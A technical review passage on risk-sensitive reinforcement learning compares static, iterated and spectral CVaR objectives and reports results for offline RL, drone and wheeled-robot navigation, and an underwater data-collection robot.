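Iterated CVaR isn't always stricter than static CVaR, however. Suppose a helicopter has a 0.1% chance of a fatal crash at each of 50 steps, and only a crash causes a loss. It crashes on 4.9% of flights, so at $\alpha = 0.05$ the static CVaR is 98% of the loss from a crash. The iterated calculation raises the chance of a crash to 2% per step, or 64% over the flight, so the iterated CVaR is only 64% of that loss. They differ because the unspent budget of ACReL's adversary grows each time the agent survives, while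 the iterated adversary starts every step with the same budget. Iterated CVaR is much more cautious about losses that accumulate, as in the ten hazards, but it can be less cautious about a single rare loss that ends the episode.

Du and colleagues also study the limit as $\alpha$ approaches 0, where the agent maximises the smallest possible return. Probabilities then no longer matter, provided they aren't zero. The iterated value for the ten hazards doesn't change, because it already equals this worst case at $\alpha = 0.1$.

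Learning under the iterated measure can require a lot of data. According to Du and colleagues, a dangerous state can have a large effect on the objective even if the agent rarely visits it. Their bound on the reward an agent loses while learning contains the smaller of two factors. One depends on how hard the rarest states are to reach, and the other is $\alpha^{-(H-1)/2}$, where $H$ is the number of steps. For ten steps at $\alpha = 0.1$, the second factor is about 32,000. Deng and colleagues avoid this exponential growth by assuming a simulator in which the learner can try any action in any state directly. The number of samples in their general bound grows with $1/\alpha^2$.

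### Choosing each action by its own CVaR

Lim and Malik (2022) showed in *Distributional Reinforcement Learning for Risk-Sensitive Policies* that the distributional rule of taking the action with the best CVaR in each state can produce a policy that is optimal for neither static nor dynamic risk, even though the rule looks like a compromise between the two.

The robot's yard and ramp illustrate the problem if we add a detour around both at a fixed cost of 13. We calculated the following values by hand at $\alpha = 0.2$.

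| Plan | Static CVaR of cost | Iterated CVaR of cost |
|---|---|---|
| Take the detour | 13 | 13 |
| Cross the yard, always take the ramp carefully | 12.8 | 14 |
| Cross the yard, take the ramp quickly only after an accident | 12.5 | 14.5 |

At the ramp, the action-by-action rule compares 4 with 5 and chooses the careful option. At the start, it compares the CVaR of the whole trip through the yard, 12.8, with 13 for the detour, so the robot sets out across the yard. The rule therefore selects the plan in the middle row. Under the static measure, the robot is too cautious after an accident and the bottom row is the best plan, while under the iterated measure, the robot should not enter the yard at all and the top row is best.

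More training would not help, because the robot in this example already knows every distribution exactly. A designer who sees such an agent take a long route could wrongly blame the rewards or the risk level.

Lim and Malik's remedy replaces the fixed comparison with a threshold that changes as rewards arrive during the episode. They report that the modified method learned better CVaR policies on both synthetic and real data. *Is Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning Properly Resolved?* (2023) objects that they did not prove that their procedure converges, and that estimating the threshold from the learned distribution can lead to the wrong policy. *Beyond CVaR* (2025), which extends static methods to spectral risk measures, adds that their analysis covers only a special setting in which some policy without memory is optimal. The robot's yard and ramp do not meet that condition.

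### When scarce data look like danger

Dynamic risk has a different use in offline reinforcement learning. *One Risk to Rule Them All* (Rigter, Lacerda and Hawes, 2022) uses it to avoid both chance losses and errors in a learned model of the task. The paper's algorithm, 1R2R, trains several neural networks on the same records to predict the next state. Their predictions should be similar where data are plentiful, and they spread apart where data are scarce.

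The agent then practises in short simulated episodes. At each step, the algorithm draws a set of possible next states from the networks and estimates the value of each. With CVaR at level 0.5, for example, it would continue from one of the states in the worst half. A standard method then trains the policy on these simulated steps together with the recorded ones.

A low predicted value can result from bad luck or from a bad guess by one of the networks, and the algorithm treats both alike. If the predictions are normally distributed and the value changes in a straight line with the next state, the CVaR of that value is

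$$\bar V - |K|\,\frac{\varphi(\Phi^{-1}(\alpha))}{\alpha}\sqrt{\sigma_A^2+\sigma_E^2},$$

where $\bar V$ is the value at the average prediction, $K$ is the slope, $\sigma_A$ is the spread due to chance and $\sigma_E$ is the disagreement between the networks. The factor before the square root is the one WCSAC applies to its cost estimates. At $\alpha = 0.1$ it is about 1.75.

With $K = 1$, a well-recorded action with a chance spread of 1 and no disagreement loses about 1.8 points, while an action with a chance spread of 0 and a disagreement of 3 loses about 5.3. Like CODAC's penalty on unfamiliar actions, the larger penalty can keep the agent away from a safe detour.

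Rigter and colleagues show the useful side of this in a task where the learner acts only once. An ordinary learner chose an action outside the recorded range, where the model wrongly predicted a high reward. With CVaR at 0.1, the learner stayed within the range and chose an action with a more predictable result over the recorded action with the best mean.

1R2R was tested on two tasks with random outcomes. In one, the agent exchanges 100 units of one currency for another before a deadline while the rate fluctuates. In the other, it sets the doses of two HIV drugs whose effectiveness varies. The table gives average scores over five seeds, and higher is better. RAMBO and TD3+BC are risk-neutral offline methods, and RAMBO also learns a model.

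| Method | Currency, CVaR at 0.1 | Currency, mean | HIV, CVaR at 0.1 | HIV, mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1R2R | 64.0 | 78.8 | 53.9 | 73.5 |
| 1R2R without risk aversion | 31.4 | 99.7 | 41.2 | 56.7 |
| 1R2R with a single network | 61.3 | 80.1 | 47.3 | 64.3 |
| CODAC | 67.6 | 74.0 | 26.7 | 59.9 |
| ORAAC | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.5 | 6.6 |
| RAMBO | 28.7 | 99.6 | 52.5 | 73.3 |
| TD3+BC | 27.0 | 100.4 | 35.8 | 70.5 |

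In the currency task, risk aversion lowered 1R2R's mean score by about 21 points and raised its score in the worst tenth of episodes by 33. CODAC did slightly better than 1R2R in the worst tenth but had a lower mean. ORAAC scored zero even on average, but IQL, a risk-neutral method, did too, so risk aversion alone is unlikely to explain ORAAC's failure.

The HIV task involved no such sacrifice, since 1R2R had the best result on both measures. But RAMBO, which is not risk-averse, came within about a point of it. This suggests that most of 1R2R's lead over the other methods came from handling errors in the model well.

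The results were more mixed for two simulated robots, Hopper and Walker2D, that random forces could knock over. On seven of the 12 training datasets, 1R2R came within 10% of the best tail score, but on others it fell well short. Its worst results were on Walker2D under strong forces. With data from a moderately skilled agent, it scored 19.4, while TD3+BC scored 48.2. With a mixture of moderate and expert data, 1R2R scored 10.8 and TD3+BC scored 60.2.

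RAMBO maximises the mean, yet it scored 19.7 and 1.9 on the same two datasets. This suggests that 1R2R's scores have a cause other than excessive caution, though caution remains a possible explanation. Both methods rely on a learned model, and Rigter and colleagues suggest that such methods perform less well on data from mixed sources. This would explain the lower of 1R2R's two scores, but not the other.

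Rigter and colleagues acknowledge that dynamic risk can be too conservative and that its level is hard to choose. Like CODAC, 1R2R was tuned using trials in the real simulator. They adjusted its risk setting and the length of its simulated episodes, and judged the results by static CVaR. They also suggest setting aversion to chance separately from aversion to missing data, which would let a designer tolerate unfamiliar routes but not dangerous ones.

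### A budget that the agent carries with it

Static CVaR can have consistent plans and step-by-step planning too, if the state includes one more number. Bäuerle and Ott showed in 2011 that everything the agent needs to remember fits into a running budget. Muni and colleagues write it as $z$ and update it after each reward $r$:

$$z' = \frac{r + z}{\gamma}.$$

At the ramp, without discounting, the best starting budget at $\alpha = 0.2$ is 4. After an accident the budget falls to −16, and every further point of cost counts in full, so the robot should go quickly. Without an accident the budget stays at 4. The robot should then take the careful option, which never exceeds the budget, while the quick one exceeds it by 6 with probability 0.1.

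In Bäuerle and Ott's version, the agent gets no reward until the end of the episode, when it pays for any overspending. If the task has no end, the payment never comes. A learner that starts with all its estimates at zero would then leave them at zero forever. Muni and colleagues spread the payment over the steps by giving the agent the reward

$$\tilde r = \min(0,\, r+z) - \min(0,\, z).$$

| Event in the robot's example | Budget before | Budget after | Reward $\tilde r$ |
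|---|---|---|---|
| Accident, cost 20 | 4 | −16 | −16 |
| Quick after an accident, cost 10 | −16 | −26 | −10 |
| Careful without an accident, cost 4 | 4 | 0 | 0 |
| Quick without an accident, cost 10 | 4 | −6 | −6 |

Without discounting, these are the rewards that Return Capping would use with a cap of −4. In the new method, the agent also observes how much of the budget is left, so it can behave differently after an accident. Dividing by $\gamma$ makes the rewards add up correctly with discounting, unlike those in Return Capping.

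An ordinary risk-neutral algorithm can now find the best action for every state and budget. The designer then chooses a risk level $\alpha$ and picks the starting budget $z \ge 0$ that maximises $v(z)/\alpha - z$, where $v(z)$ is the best expected total of the new rewards from the start. In the robot's example, $\alpha = 0.2$ and $v(4) = -1.7$, so a budget of 4 gives $-1.7/0.2 - 4 = -12.5$, the value of the best static plan.

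Muni and colleagues proved that the repeated calculation converges to the correct values from any bounded starting estimates. They also developed a version that learns from experience. Because the budget follows directly from the reward, one recorded step can update the estimates for every budget at once.

Both versions were tested on a grid where a robot loses 1 point per step and 10 points for entering a crater, and sometimes moves in an unintended direction. One training run produced policies for risk levels $\alpha$ from 0.01 to 1. As $\alpha$ fell, the robot entered fewer craters, and the policies for low $\alpha$ had a better CVaR than the risk-neutral policy. The robot switched to a longer, safer route at an $\alpha$ between about 0.5 and 0.6, and the learned version was least reliable in that range.

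The method must round the budget to a fixed set of values, 5,000 in the main test. The resulting error in CVaR is at most $\gamma\Delta/((1-\gamma)\alpha)$, where $\Delta$ is the gap between neighbouring values. If $\gamma = 0.9$ and $\Delta = 0.04$, this limit is 0.36 points at $\alpha = 1$ but 36 at $\alpha = 0.01$. The actual error can be much smaller, and in the tests the upper and lower estimates converged as the gap shrank. But a table with 5,000 entries for every state and action is practical only for small tasks. Muni and colleagues expect that neural networks could handle the budget without rounding, though they have tested only tables.

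## Robots with an adjustable level of caution

The budget method produces policies for many risk levels in one training run, but only for tasks small enough to fit in a table. Other researchers have made the risk level adjustable on drones and wheeled robots, because the right amount of caution depends on the surroundings. Choi, Dance and colleagues (2021), in *Risk-Conditioned Distributional Soft Actor-Critic for Risk-Sensitive Navigation*, note that a policy cautious enough not to scare pedestrians may be too cautious to take a robot through a narrow passage. A robot that can vary its risk level in operation could be careful near people and quick elsewhere. CeSoR also varies the risk level, but only during training.

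### A drone that sets its own risk level

Liu, van Kampen and de Croon (2023), in *Adaptive Risk-Tendency*, flew a 27.5-gram drone to a goal through obstacles it had no map of. The drone detects obstacles up to 4 metres away with four laser beams, pointed forwards, backwards, left and right. Every 0.1 seconds it picks one of four directions and one of three speeds, up to 1 metre per second. It earns 50 points for reaching the goal. It loses 25 for a collision, 0.1 for an ordinary step and up to 0.75 for a step within 20 centimetres of an obstacle. In simulation, a flight times out after 20 seconds if the drone has neither reached the goal nor collided.

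The drone's network estimates the quantiles of the remaining return for each action. To act at risk level $\alpha$, the drone averages the quantiles at levels below $\alpha$ and takes the action with the highest average. This is the action-by-action rule that can miss both the static and the dynamic optimum. Each training episode used a random risk level, so the same network works for different risk levels.

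In flight, the drone also uses these estimates to judge how uncertain its situation is. It takes the lower half of the quantiles for the action it has chosen and measures how far they lie from the median:

$$\mathrm{RTV} = \frac{2}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N/2}\left(q_i - q_{N/2}\right)^2 ,$$

where $q_1$ to $q_N$ are evenly spaced quantiles in ascending order and $q_{N/2}$ is the median. RTV stands for right truncated variance. A high value means that the action could turn out much worse than usual.

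When RTV rises, the drone lowers its risk level, and when RTV falls, the level goes back up. With the settings in the paper, the update rule simplifies to

$$\alpha_t = 0.1 + \frac{0.9}{1+\exp\left(\mathrm{RTV}_t-\mathrm{RTV}_0-w\right)},$$

where $\mathrm{RTV}_0$ is the value from which the drone starts counting and $w$ determines the initial level. With $w = 4$, the drone starts at 0.98. The level drops to 0.55 if RTV rises by 4 and to 0.12 if it rises by 8, and it always stays above 0.1.

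Liu and colleagues plot one flight along with the drone's risk level. For the first two seconds the drone is risk-neutral and flies at full speed. Between about two and eight seconds it crosses the cluttered middle of the area, where RTV is high, and keeps its distance from the obstacles. RTV then falls, and the drone flies quickly to the goal. In the same environment, a drone that is always risk-neutral passes close to the obstacles, while one with a fixed risk level of 0.1 takes a safer but slower route.

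### Arrivals, collisions and timeouts

A drone that is too cautious may never crash but still fail to arrive, so the most relevant figure is the number of timeouts. The paper doesn't list it, but it equals the number of flights that ended in neither an arrival nor a collision. The simulated tests with 12 obstacles used 100 random environments.

| Risk level | Arrived | Collided | Timed out | Average time |
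|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 59% | 17% | 24% | 18.5 s |
| 0.25 | 67% | 25% | 8% | 13.2 s |
| 0.5 | 66% | 28% | 6% | 9.5 s |
| 1 (risk-neutral) | 57% | 41% | 2% | 8.1 s |
| Adaptive | 70% | 15% | 15% | 11.8 s |

The most cautious drone and the risk-neutral one arrived about equally often but failed in different ways. The adaptive drone had about as few collisions as the most cautious one and nine points fewer timeouts. It collided less often than the drone with a fixed level of 0.25 but timed out more often, and it arrived only three points more often, a difference that could easily be chance. With six obstacles, the adaptive drone timed out in 6% of flights, compared with 11% for the drone with a fixed level of 0.1 and 3% for the risk-neutral drone. With two obstacles, every drone arrived in about 85% of flights.

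The rewards may explain some of the timeouts. A drone that hovers in a safe place for 20 seconds loses 20 points, while a collision alone loses 25. If at least a tenth of attempts to cross would end in a collision, hovering has the better CVaR at 0.1. The time limit caps the penalty for waiting, as the cap on step penalties does in the Guarded Maze. Other timeouts may have been slow flights that were close to the goal, since the average time at this risk level was only 1.5 seconds below the limit.

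Tests with the real drone took place in three 10-by-10-metre areas, with artificial trees, boards and cylinders as obstacles. A motion-capture system supplied the drone's position, and a laptop ran the policy.

| Area | Fixed at 0.1 | Adaptive | Risk-neutral |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9 of 9 arrived, 14.4 s | 9 of 9 arrived, 12.3 s | 8 of 9 arrived, 10.1 s |
| 2 | 3 of 3 arrived, 16.7 s | 3 of 3 arrived, 13.4 s | 2 of 3 arrived, 12.5 s |
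| 3 | 3 of 3 arrived, 21.5 s | 3 of 3 arrived, 18.0 s | 0 of 3 arrived |

All five failures were collisions. None of the cautious flights failed, so the only drawback of caution was longer flight times. The adaptive drone was 15 to 20% faster than the one fixed at 0.1. In the third area, the fixed drone took more than 20 seconds on average, so at least one of its three successful flights would have counted as a timeout under the simulation's time limit.

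In a fourth test, all the agents, including the adaptive one, got stuck in the corner of a U-shaped obstacle. Changing the risk level did not help, even though a stuck agent looks on a plot like one that prefers to wait. Liu and colleagues think the drone had rarely encountered such shapes in training.

### A risk level set by the operator

Choi and colleagues at Naver Labs, a South Korean robotics company, let the operator choose the risk level. The company's blog post about the work, *Risk-Sensitive Robot Navigation* (2021), suggests very cautious settings near small children and fast ones in parts of a warehouse where only robots work.

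The method extends soft actor-critic. Its critic estimates quantiles of the return, and both actor and critic receive the risk level $\alpha$ as an extra input. This input is encoded as 64 numbers, $\cos(\pi i \alpha)$ for different values of $i$, because using $\alpha$ directly generalized poorly to other levels. Each training episode uses a random level between 0 and 1. In the better of two versions, the algorithm also draws a new level whenever it reuses a recorded step. A step from a less cautious episode can therefore train the agent at more cautious levels too, which may help it learn from successes it would seldom achieve when acting cautiously.

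Choi and colleagues trained a simulated wheeled robot for 5,000 episodes and tested it for ten episodes in each of 50 new environments. The robot loses 10 points for a collision and earns points for moving towards its next waypoint. In one version it senses only what is ahead, and in the other it takes a few widely spaced readings all around. The table gives averages per episode.

| Agent and risk level | Collisions, view ahead | Reward, view ahead | Collisions, all round | Reward, all round |
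|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adjustable, 0.25 | 0.67 | 404 | 0.19 | 488 |
| Adjustable, 0.5 | 0.59 | 451 | 0.29 | 512 |
| Adjustable, 1 | 1.15 | 459 | 0.55 | 505 |
| Trained only at 0.25 | 1.05 | 432 | 0.76 | 417 |
| Ordinary soft actor-critic | 1.76 | 477 | 1.62 | 492 |

With the all-round sensor, each step towards caution reduced collisions, and the step from 1 to 0.5 did not lower the reward. With the view ahead, however, the step from 0.5 to 0.25 matched the definition of over-conservatism, because it lowered the reward by 47 points without making collisions rarer.

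The agent trained only at the 0.25 level did badly with the all-round sensor. Choi and colleagues attribute its low reward to too much caution, but it also had four times as many collisions as the adjustable policy at the same level, so it had probably failed to learn a good policy for its own objective. Confirming this would require the CVaR of the returns, not just averages. They did not report it, and they list that comparison as future work.

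The researchers also tried changing the collision penalty during operation instead of the risk level. With the forward view, doubling the penalty left the average at about 1.6 collisions per episode, while lowering the risk level from 1 to 0.5 halved the adjustable policy's collisions.

On a real robot, each agent drove a 53.7-metre office course once in each direction. The agent trained only at level 0.25 took 141 and 128 seconds, while the adjustable policy set to the same level took 107 and 114. Neither collided with anything. Ordinary soft actor-critic was about as fast as the adjustable policy but collided five times.

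Naver Labs reports that the slow robot wavered from side to side whenever it came near an obstacle. It lost time this way rather than on a long detour. In a coarse plot, such a path could look almost normal, and the caution would show only in the travel time. The office test provides little evidence of how well the adjustment works, because the adjustable policy took 221 seconds in total at both 0.25 and 0.75. The only difference was one collision at 0.75.

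### An underwater robot that transmits sooner

Risk aversion can also shorten the time a robot spends at risk. In *Mini-Batch Risk-Averse Deep Q-Learning*, the underwater robot's penalty for each move grows with its payload, and a crash destroys whatever it has not yet transmitted. A network selects the robot's next destination, either the nearest unvisited collection point or the nearest transmission point, and a shortest-path algorithm plans the route. Because the robot can't take a needlessly long route between two points, excessive caution can only mean too many trips to transmit.

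For each decision, training samples two possible next states and uses only the worse one. If the remaining cost is equally likely to be 10 or 30, the mean is 20, but the worse of two draws is 30 three times out of four and averages 25. Because this calculation is repeated at every step, it is a dynamic risk measure, though milder than CVaR at a low risk level.

The study compares this policy with a risk-neutral one and with a threshold rule. Under that rule, the robot goes to transmit if the next collection point is at least $\gamma\, d_R / I$ cells away, where $d_R$ is the distance to the transmission point, $I$ is the payload and $\gamma$ is a constant, here 2,000. Finding a suitable $\gamma$ takes an extensive search, and the value found applies to only one environment. The tests used 300 new environments on a 10-by-10 grid. Each table entry gives the mean reward, followed by the upper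 semideviation of the loss, which is the average amount by which losses exceed their mean, counting the excess as zero for losses below the mean.

| Policy | No crashes | 5% crash risk per step | 10% crash risk per step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risk-neutral | 229 / 742 | 127 / 211 | 38 / 122 |
| Risk-averse | 220 / 719 | 129 / 186 | 52 / 112 |
| Threshold rule | 62 / 805 | −67 / 212 | −98 / 119 |

Without crashes, the risk-averse policy has a 4% lower mean and a 3% smaller semideviation. With crashes, it does better on both measures. Training included no explicit crashes for either policy and represented them only through the discount factor. The risk-averse policy handled this difference better because it had trained on the worse of two outcomes.

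The threshold rule loses most of the reward for almost no benefit. At a crash risk of 5%, its semideviation is about the same as the risk-neutral policy's, but its mean reward is 194 points lower, so its bad outcomes are far worse.

The paper calls this rule highly conservative, but the printed formula does not appear to be. With a payload of 100 and a transmission point 3 cells away, the robot would transmit only if the next collection point were at least 60 cells away. On a small grid, it would almost always keep collecting as its payload grew. If the formula is printed correctly, the rule delays transmission too long, and its low reward does not result from caution.

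In the paper's plotted paths, which contain no crashes, the risk-averse robot makes a few extra visits to transmission points because it transmits early. For a 7-by-7 grid with one transmission point, the paper reports a mean reward of 123 for the risk-neutral policy (semideviation 355), 136 for the risk-averse policy (339) and 63 for the threshold rule (375). The extra visits raised the mean reward by about 10%, though they might look needless on the plot.

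### Better averages at no cost to the tail

Even at the right risk level, an agent can take needless detours, because CVaR ignores differences between outcomes outside the tail. Suppose the worst 20% of a delivery robot's trips cost 12 or more. On a lucky trip, the robot has accumulated a cost of only 3 when it must choose between two roads. The safe road always costs 6. The short one costs 2 with probability 0.9 and 8 with probability 0.1, so its mean cost is 2.6. Even if the short road costs 8, the total is 11, which is outside the tail. Both choices therefore give the same CVaR, and a robot that optimises only CVaR has no reason to prefer the short road.

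The planner of Rigter and colleagues, which is also a chapter of Rigter's thesis, adds that reason. It first finds a policy for CVaR. Once a run can no longer affect the CVaR, the planner allows any action $a$ that satisfies

$$c + Q_{\text{worst}}(s,a) \le q ,$$

where $c$ is the cost so far, $Q_{\text{worst}}$ is the highest further cost that could follow if the agent acted as safely as possible after $a$, and $q$ is the cost at which the tail begins. Among the allowed actions it chooses those with the lowest mean cost.

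In one test, a submarine looks for treasure on a grid. Each step adds 5 to its cost, and it often drifts into a neighbouring square. Larger treasures lie further away, and if it has found none after 15 steps, it must return with nothing, at a total cost of 575. At $\alpha = 0.02$, a planner that considered only CVaR had a mean cost of 403, and adding the second objective reduced this to 352. The two planners had CVaRs of 502 and 503, a difference within sampling error. A risk-neutral planner had a mean cost of 315, but its worst 2% of runs all ended without treasure. The second objective thus removed more than half of the extra mean cost that the CVaR-only planner had compared with the risk-neutral one.

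The condition is strict, because even a one-in-a-million chance of exceeding $q$ rules out an action. The planner also needs a complete model of the task. *Beyond CVaR* reports that Hau and colleagues found the optimality claims for the underlying CVaR calculation inaccurate, so the first stage may not find a CVaR-optimal policy. The improvement in the second stage still holds, because replacing actions outside the tail with others that also stay outside it cannot make the CVaR worse.

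### Counting every outcome

If waiting has the best CVaR, choosing the best mean among CVaR-optimal policies still leaves the robot at the depot. An objective that gives some weight to every outcome can change that. *Beyond CVaR* uses spectral risk measures, which are weighted averages of all the quantiles:

$$\mathrm{SRM}_\phi(R) = \int_0^1 \phi(u)\, q_u(R)\, du .$$

The weights $\phi(u)$ add up to 1 and never increase as outcomes improve. For CVaR, the weight is $1/\alpha$ inside the tail and zero outside. The underwater robot's worse-of-two rule belongs to the same family, with weights that fall steadily from 2 for the worst outcome to 0 for the best.

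A simple mixed objective is half the mean plus half the CVaR at 0.2. Each outcome in the worst fifth then has a weight of 3, and every other outcome has a weight of 0.5. The delivery robot's direct route, with a mean of 14 and a CVaR of −10, scores 2. The detour still scores 5 and waiting −5. When the detour is open, the robot takes it, as before. When the detour is locked, a robot using pure CVaR waits, but one using the mixed objective delivers by the direct route. It does so whenever the mean's weight is above about 0.21.

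The paper tested the same mixture on a version of Lunar Lander with wind. An agent trained only on CVaR at 0.2 had a mean return of 22.3 and a CVaR of −13.5. With the mixture, the mean was 31.7 and the CVaR was −2.9. Training on CVaR alone therefore led to a worse CVaR on average, which suggests a learning failure. The paper attributes this to blindness to success, since including the mean makes training use the good episodes. But the CVaR varied between seeds with a standard deviation of 15 to 21 points, so the size of the improvement is very uncertain.

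With the mixture, a higher mean sometimes comes with a lower CVaR. In a simulated trading task, the mixture doubled the mean from 0.56 to 1.11, but the CVaR at 0.2 fell from −0.21 to −0.68. A designer who chooses the mixture has to accept this possibility, whereas the planner of Rigter and colleagues rules it out.

### When the estimate of danger is wrong

A robot that adjusts its own caution may relax where it underestimates the danger. This could happen to the drone because the same network supplies both its action values and its warning signal. RTV measures only the uncertainty that comes from chance and from what the sensors cannot see, so it misses gaps in what the network has learned. The drone in the plotted flight also starts risk-neutral, before it has any information about the obstacles ahead. If $\mathrm{RTV}_0$ is the first reading of a flight, a drone that takes off in a dangerous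 place will treat that level of danger as normal.

Another weakness of the update rule is that it measures the spread only for the action the drone has just chosen, and a cautious action usually has a small spread. A cautious action can therefore lower RTV and raise the risk level for the next decision, even though the obstacle is still there. The paper doesn't report whether this happened.

A fixed low risk level would not always be safer than an adjustable one. If the network's predictions miss a hazard completely, the predicted returns fall in a narrow range for every action. The CVaR is then close to the mean at every risk level, so a cautious drone makes nearly the same choice as a risk-neutral one. An adjustable level adds danger when the chosen action looks safe and the network correctly predicts the risk of a faster one. Warnings about unfamiliar places would need a separate signal,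 such as the disagreement between several networks that 1R2R uses.

*Beyond CVaR* shows that even an agent with a fixed static objective changes its risk level during an episode, so doing so is not a mistake in itself. In one of its examples, the agent starts at a level of 0.4, which rises to 0.5 if it moves to the state with worse prospects and falls to 0.25 if it moves to the better one. These new levels are the fractions of each state's outcomes that belong to the overall tail. The agent becomes less cautious when its prospects worsen, whereas the drone becomes more cautious when its possible losses grow. The drone's rule therefore can't be justified as a way of maximising CVaR over the whole flight, and the case for it rests on test results.

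Those results don't show a higher collision rate. The adaptive drone collided in 11%, 17% and 15% of simulated flights with two, six and 12 obstacles, compared with 9%, 15% and 17% at a fixed level of 0.1. But the simulated test environments resembled those used in training, where the estimates should be most reliable. The real drone flew 15 times without a collision in surroundings that were new to it, but a drone that crashed on 18% of flights would have about a 5% chance of doing the same.

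An operator can know things that the robot's sensors don't detect, such as that children are in the building. The operator could therefore set an upper limit, and the robot would adjust its level only below that limit. Neither study tested this. In the simulations with 12 obstacles, the drone with a fixed level of 0.5 collided in 28% of flights and timed out in 6%, compared with 41% and 2% for the risk-neutral drone.
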